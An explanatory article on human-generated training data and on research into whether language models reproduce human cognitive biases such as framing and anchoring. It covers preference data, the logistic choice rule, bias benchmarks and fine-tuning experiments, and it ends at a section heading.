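# Human-generated training data and the difficulty of modelling human decisions

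## What human data records and what a model learns from it

Human-generated training data is the text, demonstrations, ratings, comparisons, clicks and experimental choices that people produce and developers use to train AI systems. These systems include language models and programs that recommend films or forecast what a shopper will buy. People make mistakes, contradict one another and change their minds, and the data contains all of this. This raises the question of how far a trained system reproduces these inconsistencies. An older question, from psychology and economics, is why it is so hard to write down a model of how people decide, or to learn one from examples. The two questions are connected because anyone who wants to correct for human error in training data needs some account of how people err.

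### Four kinds of data

Text is by far the largest kind of human-generated training data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Few developers publish the contents of their pretraining data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretraining data for the institute's Olmo 3 models contained 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from computer code on GitHub, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and describes it as a mixture of public, partner-supplied, synthetic and human-written material.

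Developers filter and reweight web text before training on it. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after filtering them and removing duplicates. It then scored the remaining documents for quality and repeated the best ones. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% is left out and the top 5% appears seven times. A pretrained model therefore learns from how often statements appear in a curated collection, which may differ a good deal from how often people make them.

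In a demonstration, a person writes or performs the output that a model should give. Developers use these examples for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mentions "carefully prepared examples" in its public notice on training. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office tasks.

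Human ratings and comparisons are used at a later stage of training. The model produces several responses to one prompt, and human reviewers judge them. Anthropic lists quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy as the criteria. Records of which response a person judged better are called preference data. Developers often use these records to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and the scores guide further training of the language model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 5. It also lists users' clicks on feedback buttons and chats that users have agreed to share as possible sources of training data.

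Recorded choices show what people picked, such as a link, a product or an answer in an experiment. Recommender systems train directly on clicks, and psychologists train models of behaviour on experimental choices. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe one dataset with decisions about more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Another, from the Moral Machine project, holds more than 10 million answers about which pedestrians an autonomous vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. Language model training usually has no separate stage for such records, though some researchers fine-tune language models on them.

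The human share of the data shrinks after pretraining. In the second stage of Olmo 3's training, sources that the developers label synthetic supply about 57% of the tokens. Comparisons between responses no longer require a person either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) pairs a response from a model with 3 billion parameters with one from a model half that size, and counts the larger model's response as the better one. Training on these pairs worked about as well as training on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, except on one chat benchmark. The Olmo team adopted this method for its own preference data. However, the models that write synthetic data learned from human text, so human habits may still reach the next model indirectly.

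### Bias, noise and disagreement

Human answers to the same question vary for different reasons. Someone who allows twenty minutes every morning for a drive that takes thirty has a cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated standard. The standard here is an accurate forecast. The error is in the same direction each time, so averaging over a month of mornings does not remove it.

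Decision noise is unsystematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey that asks the same person twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week. The true figure is three, but the person says two on one occasion and four on the other, so averaging the two answers helps.

Disagreement is a stable difference between people. One colleague always finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another never does, and neither is necessarily wrong. Pooling their answers produces an even split that looks exactly like noise.

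To separate these sources, Chew and colleagues treat labelling as a measurement. They give each label a hidden score, the tendency of a person to label an item correctly:

score = μj + βj + ρi + σijt

Here μj stands for the true label of item j, βj for the item's difficulty, ρi for person i's lasting tendencies, and σijt for whatever varies from one occasion t to the next. A logistic curve turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. For subjective tasks, the model also includes a term δij, the person's own stable reading of the item, so that two people can have different true labels for the same item.

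The researchers applied the approach to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators had judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. With the group's consensus as the standard, the hidden score varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74), less between annotators (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but that figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves.

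The result changed when only labels that the annotator later rejected counted as errors. Ambiguity then lowered the odds of an error by about a third. Annotators mostly stood by their own readings of the sentences they disagreed on. With only four annotators, the estimate of how much people differ is imprecise.

This analysis needs repeated judgements from the same people, because nobody can tell noise from disagreement with one answer per person. Most training sets have no repeated judgements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites a count in which more than 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain disagreement. Pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Other major preference datasets have only one annotator or one consensus label per example, which hides any disagreement.

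### Why imitation copies frequencies

Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations both work by imitation. Write p for the frequency with which people give each answer in a certain context, and q for the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ p log q

The sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose that 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, and let q now stand for the model's probability of A. The loss is then −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns 50% to A has a loss of 0.69, one that assigns 90% has 0.76, and one that assigns 99% has 1.39, because it gives only 1% to an answer that 30% of people choose.

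The same holds for any number of answers. The loss equals the entropy of p, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Real models have limited data and capacity, so they only come close to the minimum loss.

People may answer A 70% of the time for several reasons. Seventy people in a hundred may always answer A while the other thirty never do, or all hundred may answer A seven times in ten. A may be correct, or it may be the result of a common bias. The loss and the best model are the same in every case, but more context can separate some of these cases. If the preceding text shows what sort of person is writing, the model can move its probability towards 1 or 0 where people disagree with each other, but context about the writer doesn't help where each person's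 answer varies randomly.

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the developer decides how to choose among them. If the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, sampling at random from those probabilities produces A in about 70% of runs, while taking the most probable answer produces A every time. Developers can also set a "temperature" between these two policies. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so A comes out about 84% of the time.

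If 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, whether a model should always give the most probable answer depends on why people's answers differ. If A is correct and the B answers are slips, always answering A raises accuracy from 70% to 100%, which is one way a model can outperform the people it imitates. If A is the product of a bias, always answering A turns an error that 70% of people make into one that the model always makes. If people disagree about the answer, always answering A removes the minority's view from the output.

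### The logistic choice rule

Imitation requires no notion of what an answer is worth to anybody. Reward models do, and so do most attempts to learn people's goals from their behaviour. They need an assumption that links value to choice, and the commonest is the logistic choice rule:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

P(A) is the probability that a person chooses option A when the alternative is B. The values, or utilities, of the two options to that person are uA and uB, and exp is the exponential function. The number b, zero or greater, measures how strongly choices follow value. With b = 0, the person picks at random. If A is worth one unit more than B, the person chooses A 73% of the time with b = 1 and 95% of the time with b = 3.

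The rule is a softened version of expected utility theory, under which a rational agent always chooses the option with the highest average utility. Ho and Griffiths explain that engineers and economists commonly keep the assumption of rationality but allow for some randomness. They make the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, which gives the formula above when there are two options and b = 1. Robotics researchers tend to call this rule Boltzmann rationality, and its usual name for paired comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model.

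Turned round, the rule yields values from observed choices:

uA − uB = (1/b) log(P(A)/(1 − P(A)))

A 70/30 split implies a difference in value of 0.85 when b = 1. Choices between two options reveal only the product of b and the difference, so a firm preference held by an erratic person looks the same as a weak preference held by a careful one. Under the rule, people choose the worse option only through noise, and they do so more often when the two values are closer. The rule has no term for bias, and it also misrepresents disagreement. If seventy people are certain of A and thirty are certain of B, it describes the group as having a mild preference for A, which none of them has.

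### The disease problem

In a well-known experiment on bias, described in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that threatens to kill 600 people in the United States. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose Programme A.

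A second group, of 155 students, read the same story with different descriptions of the programmes. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Either majority's choice is defensible on its own, since a person can be consistently cautious or consistently bold. The reversal is inconsistent because a change of wording should not alter a preference between identical outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman call the way a person conceives of the options, outcomes and probabilities a "decision frame", and this kind of reversal is a framing effect. Different people answered each version, but the gap of 50 percentage points is about ten times its standard error, too large to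 be due to chance. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

The logistic rule, with b = 1, implies the following values:

| Description of outcomes | Chose the sure programme | Implied value of sure programme minus gamble | Share predicted by one pair of values fitted to both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | log(0.72/0.28) = +0.94 | 47% |
| Deaths | 22% | log(0.22/0.78) = −1.27 | 47% |

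No single pair of values fits both rows, because the sure programme would have to be worth both more and less than the gamble. Changing b does not help, because it scales both differences and cannot change the sign of only one. The best compromise is a difference of about −0.13, which implies that people only slightly prefer the gamble, and its prediction is wrong by 25 percentage points for each group. To fit both rows, the values have to depend on the description, as they do in Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, which treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

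A text model does not have this difficulty. It learns a probability for each answer given the preceding words, and the two versions of the problem are worded differently. The imitation loss does not require the two answers to agree, so the model can assign 72% to the sure programme after one version and 22% after the other. Its average loss over both groups is then 0.56, against 0.69 for the single pair of values, which is about the same as a coin toss. Training by imitation therefore rewards a model for reproducing the framing effect.

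The disease problem leaves open which of the two majorities made the mistake, but another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems leaves little doubt. They asked 150 people to make two choices together. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Some 73% made both of these choices, and 3% made the opposite pair. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. A model that imitated people perfectly would mostly choose the worse pair when the decisions are presented separately and always choose the better pair when they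 are combined.

### Copying, predicting, explaining and inferring

A model that answers both versions of the disease problem in human proportions has copied a choice. Predicting a choice means saying in advance what people will do, even in situations with no record, such as when 60 lives are at stake or both descriptions appear side by side. Copying and predicting give the same answers on familiar wordings, but a model that only copies may have nothing to go by on new ones. Ho and Griffiths use the term "forward model" for a system that predicts behaviour from assumptions about people's beliefs and goals, and they say it should be accurate and apply in new contexts. Theories of decision have tended to be stronger on one of these and weaker on the other. Expected utility theory applies anywhere but is often wrong. The many biases psychologists have documented since the 1970s describe particular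 situations accurately but give little guidance on which bias will dominate in a new one.

Explaining a choice means identifying the process that produced it, and a model that predicts the choice well may not help with this. Machine learning often produces models that nobody can interpret. Researchers whose work Ho and Griffiths review got around this with the Moral Machine answers by using such a model to find flaws in a simpler, interpretable one, which they revised until it predicted about as well. Even then, different explanations can fit the same data. The students in the disease problem may have disliked sure losses more than they valued sure gains, or they may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Either would produce a reversal, and telling them apart requires another experiment.

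Inferring what a person wanted means working backward from the action to the goal, and Ho and Griffiths call a system that does this an inverse model. A health official who wanted to act on the students' behalf would need one. The first group's answers favour the sure programme and the second group's favour the gamble, so the official has to add an assumption about what people care about. The official could assume that the lives-saved description brings it out, that the deaths description does, or that people care only about the expected number of survivors and are indifferent between the programmes. All three assumptions fit the same 307 answers, but they lead to different conclusions about which programme to choose.

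## Tests of language models with tasks from psychology

Training by imitation rewards a model for reproducing the contradictory majorities in the disease problem. To find out whether trained models reproduce them, researchers have given models tests that psychologists devised for people. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) examines how belief affects logical reasoning. People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, even when the conclusion does not follow. For example, "All mammals breathe air, whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" seems valid, but the same reasoning would make lizards mammals. The paper reports a similar tendency in language models.

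Binz and Schulz (2023) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a battery of psychological tasks. According to *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a paper on how numbers in a prompt affect a model's estimates, GPT-3 showed human-like patterns in several tasks, reasoned weakly, and was sensitive to experimental conditions. Later surveys cover more biases and far more questions.

### Control and treatment prompts

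Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote a pair of question templates for each of 30 biases. The control version is neutral, and the treatment version contains a change that should trigger the bias. GPT-4o filled in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios, five times for each scenario and bias, which produced 30,000 pairs. The researchers checked 300 pairs by hand and found flaws in three. They then tested 20 models. Each model answered the two versions in separate calls, so it could not compare them.

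Anchoring is the influence of a previously mentioned number on a later judgement. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) quotes a pair of anchoring prompts from this dataset. The model takes the role of a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company, who must allocate part of the testing equipment to a new protocol. The control prompt asks which allocation level the manager chooses, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" and then repeats the control question.

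For most of the tests, Malberg and colleagues score the two answers with this formula:

score = k(a1 − a2)/max(a1, a2)

Here a1 is the answer to the control prompt and a2 is the answer to the treatment prompt. The sign k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. For a high anchor such as 74%, k is −1. If a model answers 50% without the anchor and 70% with it, the score is −(50 − 70)/70 = 0.29. If it answers 50% both times, the score is 0. If the anchor lowers its answer from 50% to 30%, the score is −0.4.

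The score lies between −1 and 1 and measures proportional change, so a rise from 10% to 20% scores 0.5, while a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. Malberg and colleagues also give a more general formula, which replaces each answer with its distance from a reference value. With 74% as the reference and k = 1, answers of 50% and 70% become distances of 24 and 4, and the score is (24 − 4)/24 = 0.83. Scores for different biases are therefore hard to compare, and they don't measure whether people would shift as far on the same question.

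A single pair may differ by chance, so the researchers averaged over many pairs. A program that picked options at random averaged about zero on each bias. When the researchers ignored the sign of each score before averaging, the random program averaged 0.54 and the 20 models averaged 0.36. The signed averages are more informative because the unsigned average mixes bias with decision noise.

Most of the signed averages were positive. Framing averaged 0.41 across the models, anchoring 0.39 and loss aversion 0.33. The highest average was 0.54 for information bias, the habit of asking for more information when it cannot change the decision. Scores for the same bias varied widely between models. On anchoring, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.60 and WizardLM-2 7B, a smaller model, scored −0.05. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between bias and a model's size or general ability.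 The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B (2024), had low scores, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

People tend to prefer the current state of affairs, and investors tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. In tests of these two biases, the models on average showed a strong bias in the opposite direction, preferring change in both. They might have copied people's advice rather than their choices, since much writing about investment warns against holding on to losing shares.

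### Eight biases in 45 models

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested fewer biases on more models. Psychologists helped to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. The researchers filled in each scenario in 25 ways and wrote each version at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts per model. They tested 45 models, 20 of them at several temperatures, and collected 2,887,500 responses in total. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, all from early 2025 or shortly before.

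Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. More detail in the prompt reduced availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by character and neglecting circumstances) by up to 8.8%.

This survey has no matched control. Each scenario has an answer that counts as biased, and a model's score depends on how often it gives that answer. In one example, the model can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the 100 coins counts as bias, whether or not a different wording would have changed the choice. The researchers extracted answers automatically by searching each response for text resembling one of the options and for positive or negative words nearby. This method may misread some responses.

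Larger models tended to give fewer biased answers, but the size of this effect is unclear. For models with more than 32 billion parameters, the paper's abstract gives a reduction "in 39.5% of cases", while its introduction gives a reduction of up to 39.5%. Both versions differ from what Malberg and colleagues found, and the two surveys used different questions, models and scoring.

### Questions of preference and questions of belief

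Some of these tests concern what a person wants, and others what a person should believe. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the two separately, using 16 questions from published psychology experiments. Six were about preferences, such as a choice between gambles, and the standard for these was expected utility theory. Ten were about beliefs, such as the probability of an event, and the standard for these was Bayes' law, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

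One preference question, from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts:

- You have been given $1,000. You can have another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing.
- You have been given $2,000. You can lose $500 for certain, or take an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing.

In both parts, the certain option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the certain gain in the first part and the gamble in the second, a reversal like the one in the disease problem. Bini and colleagues label this pair of answers "human-like", the certain option in both parts "rational", and any other combination "other". Their definition of "rational" is stricter than expected utility theory, which also allows someone who enjoys risk to gamble both times.

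The researchers put each question 100 times to twelve models, three from each of four developers. The results for the four models that they treat as the benchmark were:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 5 | 10 |
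| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 3 | 5 |

As models became larger or more advanced, their preferences became more human-like and their beliefs more rational. Claude 2 (2023) gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question. Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) gave mostly rational answers to five belief questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro (2023) to two.

The 100 repetitions show how consistently a model answers one wording of one question. There are still only six preference questions, so a gap of one or two questions between models may reflect the choice of questions. The temperature was 0.5, which makes a model's common answers even more common, so the split between its answers does not reliably show whether it reproduces the proportions found among people.

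Two tasks from experimental economics gave similar results in the six models that could read charts. The first was to forecast a series in which each value depends partly on the previous one:

xt = μ + ρxt−1 + εt

The constant μ sets the level of the series, ρ measures how much of one value carries over to the next, and εt is random. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the last value was 10, the best forecast is 5. A forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.8 will predict 8. People tend to overestimate ρ, and so did the three models that Bini and colleagues treat as smaller, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The three larger models came closer to the true value.

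The second task was to decide how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in a stock after seeing a chart of its price. People invest different amounts depending on how visually striking the price movements are. The models did too, and the effect was stronger in the larger models.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback gives advanced models human-like preferences, while more data and computing power help them work out correct statistical answers. They call both ideas conjectures and did not test them. They found that telling a model to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made its answers modestly more rational, both on questions about preferences and on statistical questions.

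### Looking for bias inside a model

A model's answers do not show how it arrived at them. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The study tested three models from 2024 and examined the activations of two, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the prompt to one of two classes, depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe classifies new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes the classes, though the model doesn't necessarily use it when it answers.

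In the first version of the experiment, the probes distinguished two classes of prompts with more than 99% accuracy. Both classes contained a bias trigger, and one also had an instruction to think carefully. Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes had detected the instruction, since they succeeded even in the early layers, where the model has done little processing of meaning.

The second version gave both classes guidance in the same form. For biases of judgement, one set of prompts stated that earlier examples of similar situations are often reliable indicators of future performance, while the other stated that they do not reliably predict it. Accuracy averaged 97.8%, ranging from 93.9% for social stereotypes to 99.8% for judgement.

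The 97.8% is how accurately the probes distinguished prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that discouraged it, not biased answers from unbiased ones. A probe could succeed by detecting a negation in the guidance, even if the guidance had no effect on the model's choice. For the social prompts, accuracy in Llama peaked at the second of its 80 layers, which looks more like recognition of wording than detection of a bias. Probes trained on one model were 49.7% accurate on the other, about the same as guessing.

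Huang and colleagues then tried to change the models' behaviour. They took the average difference between the activations for the two sets of prompts and subtracted a multiple of it while the model was answering. At the best settings, this reduced the score for biased answers by 26% to 32%. However, subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did better by only 1.6%. A direction learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. At the setting for judgement, Qwen's score on a set of 25 other benchmarks also fell by 19.0 percentage points. Much of the reduction in bias may therefore come from generally disturbing the model's usual responses, so it is weak evidence that the researchers had found the source of any particular bias.

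### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning step by step could let a model notice a mistake before it answers. Some developers now train models to reason at length and reward them for correct answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics. This training rewards the correct answer even when most people get the question wrong. It would probably help more with questions of belief, many of which have a correct answer, than with questions of preference, where people may reasonably choose differently.

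The surveys offer only indirect evidence on whether training in long reasoning reduces bias. Malberg and colleagues let each model reason freely before it chose an option, and the models still showed anchoring and framing effects, but most had no special training in long reasoning. The survey by Knipper and colleagues included some models with such training. One of them, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview (2024), gave biased answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024), a smaller model without it. QwQ was slightly less biased on framing (15.5% against 17.8%) and more biased on choices between gambles (35.9% against 25.7%).

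These two models also differ in their developer, training data and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that a model trained to reason can still give many of the answers that Knipper and colleagues count as biased. A better test would compare one model's answers to the same questions before and after reasoning training, or vary how long the model reasons.

Instructing models to avoid bias is a simpler remedy, with mixed results. In the behavioural tests by Huang and colleagues, the three models chose the first option listed between 77% and 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. Telling the models to disregard the order made a large difference, but for biases of judgement such as anchoring, instructions against bias lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

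### Whether human-like answers come from people

A model that chooses the certain gain and then the gamble, as most people do, may have learned this pattern from the choices and opinions in human text or from accounts of the experiment itself. Bini and colleagues used questions in their published form, and the best known of these appear in textbooks and articles along with the results. Such texts usually give the most common choice for questions about preferences and the correct answer for questions about beliefs. A model that had memorized them would give human-like answers to the first kind of question and rational answers to the second, which is broadly what Bini and colleagues found.

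Gemini 1.5 Pro is one of several models tested in both their study and that of Malberg and colleagues. It gave mostly rational answers to all ten published belief questions, including one on anchoring, but its average score on the newly generated anchoring questions was 0.41. Memory of the published question would explain the difference. Another explanation is that there is no correct share of testing equipment to allocate, so the number in the prompt is one of the few clues available.

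Memorised training data cannot account for every human-like result. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which they told models acting as sellers to use anchoring. They found that anchoring influenced models much as it influences people. A negotiation is less likely than a textbook question to match something in the training data. New questions can also enter the training data once researchers publish them, and Malberg and colleagues released their dataset with a request that nobody train models on it.

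The way researchers present a question matters too. Malberg and colleagues presented control and treatment separately, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the two versions of the disease problem. Bini and colleagues instead put both parts of the $1,000 question in one prompt and told the model to treat them as separate. A model given both parts could recognize that they are equivalent. In *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) object that studies of models often borrow one kind of psychological experiment, and that this choice affects how well people perform.

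Researchers also disagree about which answers are biased. Knipper and colleagues count taking 100 coins for certain as bias because the gamble yields 150 on average. Expected utility theory, which Bini and colleagues use as their standard, allows a person to give up some average gain for safety. For a person who owns 60 coins and values wealth by its logarithm, the certain option has a utility of log 160 = 5.08 and the gamble has a utility of 0.8 log 260 + 0.2 log 10 = 4.91, so taking the 100 coins is rational. The same person with 1,000 coins should gamble, because the certain option then has a utility of 7.00 and the gamble 7.04. The question does not specify how many coins the player has.

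In another example from Knipper and colleagues, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in a shirt and dress trousers, and have to guess which is the therapist. Choosing the person in the shirt counts as bias, on the grounds that either could equally be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of occupation. If half of electricians wear overalls and one therapist in fifty does, Bayes' law gives odds of 49 to 1 that the person in the shirt is the therapist, so the supposedly biased answer is the better guess.

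Malberg and colleagues' test of loss aversion has a similar difficulty. The model chooses between a certain gain of a and a gamble with an even chance of winning λa or losing a, where λ is greater than 2. They describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but its average value is (λ − 1)a/2, which is greater than a only if λ is greater than 3. With λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75a on average. The certain gain is then both safer and better on average, but the test counts choosing it as loss aversion.

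Even when a bias is real, people and models may show it for different reasons. Someone who hears "more than 74%" in a question may start from that number and adjust too little, or may assume that the questioner had a reason to mention it. A language model may give a higher answer because numbers that appear close together in text tend to be similar. Each of these would raise the average answer and produce a positive score. *Anchors in the Machine* therefore warns against treating similar behaviour as evidence that people and models use the same process.

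Malberg and colleagues test for social desirability bias, the tendency to present oneself in a favourable light, by asking a model whether statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" are true of it. They tell the model in one prompt that its answer is confidential, and in the other that it will be public. People may change their answers in public to protect their reputation. A model with no reputation to protect may make the same change only because it has learned from human text that people write differently for an audience. To establish that human text causes the shift, researchers would have to change the training data and see whether the shift changes with it.

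## Training experiments that trace biases to their source

Few researchers can afford to pretrain the same large model on several collections of text. Most change the fine-tuning data instead, which costs far less, or train small models from scratch on data they control.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets, a method they call cross-tuning, and checked whether the resulting biases followed the pretrained model or the dataset. The models were OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3, and T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google. The datasets were the ones the models' developers had used for fine-tuning. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's was Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single instructions with answers.

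The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning adds. They scored the twelve models on 32 biases by comparing their answers to control and treatment prompts. Thirty came from the dataset by Malberg and colleagues. The other two were belief bias and the certainty effect, a preference for a certain outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average.

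Four of the biases illustrate the range of results. Each figure is an average over three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The scores for framing and hindsight bias (seeing past events as more predictable than they were) depend on the pretrained model and hardly change with the dataset. Loss aversion scores depend on the dataset and are positive after training on Tulu-2 and slightly negative after Flan. Status quo bias scores depend on neither, and they vary widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 differed only in the seed but scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27.

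To combine all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They divided the points into two groups, first by pretrained model and then by dataset, and measured how well each division separated them. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For a single model, let a be the average distance to the other models in its group and b the average distance to the models in the other group:

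s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the models in each group are nearly identical and the groups are far apart. It is 0 if a model is equally close to both groups, and negative if it is closer to the other group. The silhouette score of a whole grouping is the average of its models' scores.

Grouping by pretrained model gave a score of 0.104. Grouping by dataset gave 0.028, not much above the 0.014 from random groupings. Only the grouping by pretrained model did better than 95% of shuffled groupings.

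A score of 0.104 is still low. Models built on the same pretrained model were 1.18 units apart on average, and models built on different ones were 1.33 apart, so common pretraining brought two models about 11% closer. A common dataset brought them about 4% closer. A finer analysis used 6,000 scores per model, most of them for single scenarios. Its silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretrained models and 0.034 for datasets, both above chance, so the dataset also had a detectable effect. In a web summary of the study, Itzhak and colleagues write that pretraining "overwhelmingly determines" a model's bias pattern, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

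The researchers repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, three from each. Each model had been trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another collection of conversations. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, while grouping them by dataset gave 0.014. This agrees with the main result, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if grouping by pretrained model scored highest of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

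### What the swap leaves open

Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning than the original developers used, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a smaller set of additional weights. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models kept at least 85% of the original improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but they reproduced the original biases less well. The fully fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.44 on framing, 0.86 on status quo bias and 0.90 on favouring one's own group. The lighter versions trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.11, 0.19 and 0.19. Heavier fine-tuning might therefore have given the dataset more influence. The check on the fully fine-tuned Llama2 and Mistral models reduces this concern, but six models are too few to rule it out.

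Besides their pretraining text, OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and how they divide text into tokens. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to an anchor or a change of wording, and their effects would be mistaken for effects of pretraining when the results are grouped by pretrained model. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are more similar in design, but they too come from different developers with different training methods. The study supports the claim that much of a model's bias pattern is in place before fine-tuning. Testing the stronger claim that the pattern comes from human text would require pretraining one design on different texts, which Itzhak and colleagues did not do because of the cost.

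The models' age and size also limit the result. All four pretrained models have 7 to 11 billion parameters and date from early 2024 or earlier. Bini and colleagues found that answers to questions about preferences and beliefs changed as models became larger or more advanced, so the relative influence of pretraining and fine-tuning may have changed too. Developers also now put much more effort into the stages after pretraining.

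A change that both datasets produce would also not show up in the grouping, because every model in the comparison had been fine-tuned. Suppose one pretrained model has a bias score of 0 and another has 0.2, and fine-tuning on either dataset adds 0.3. The scores are then 0.3 and 0.5, so the models group perfectly by pretraining even though most of the bias comes from fine-tuning. To detect such a shift, researchers have to compare a model with its version from before fine-tuning.

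### Before and after fine-tuning

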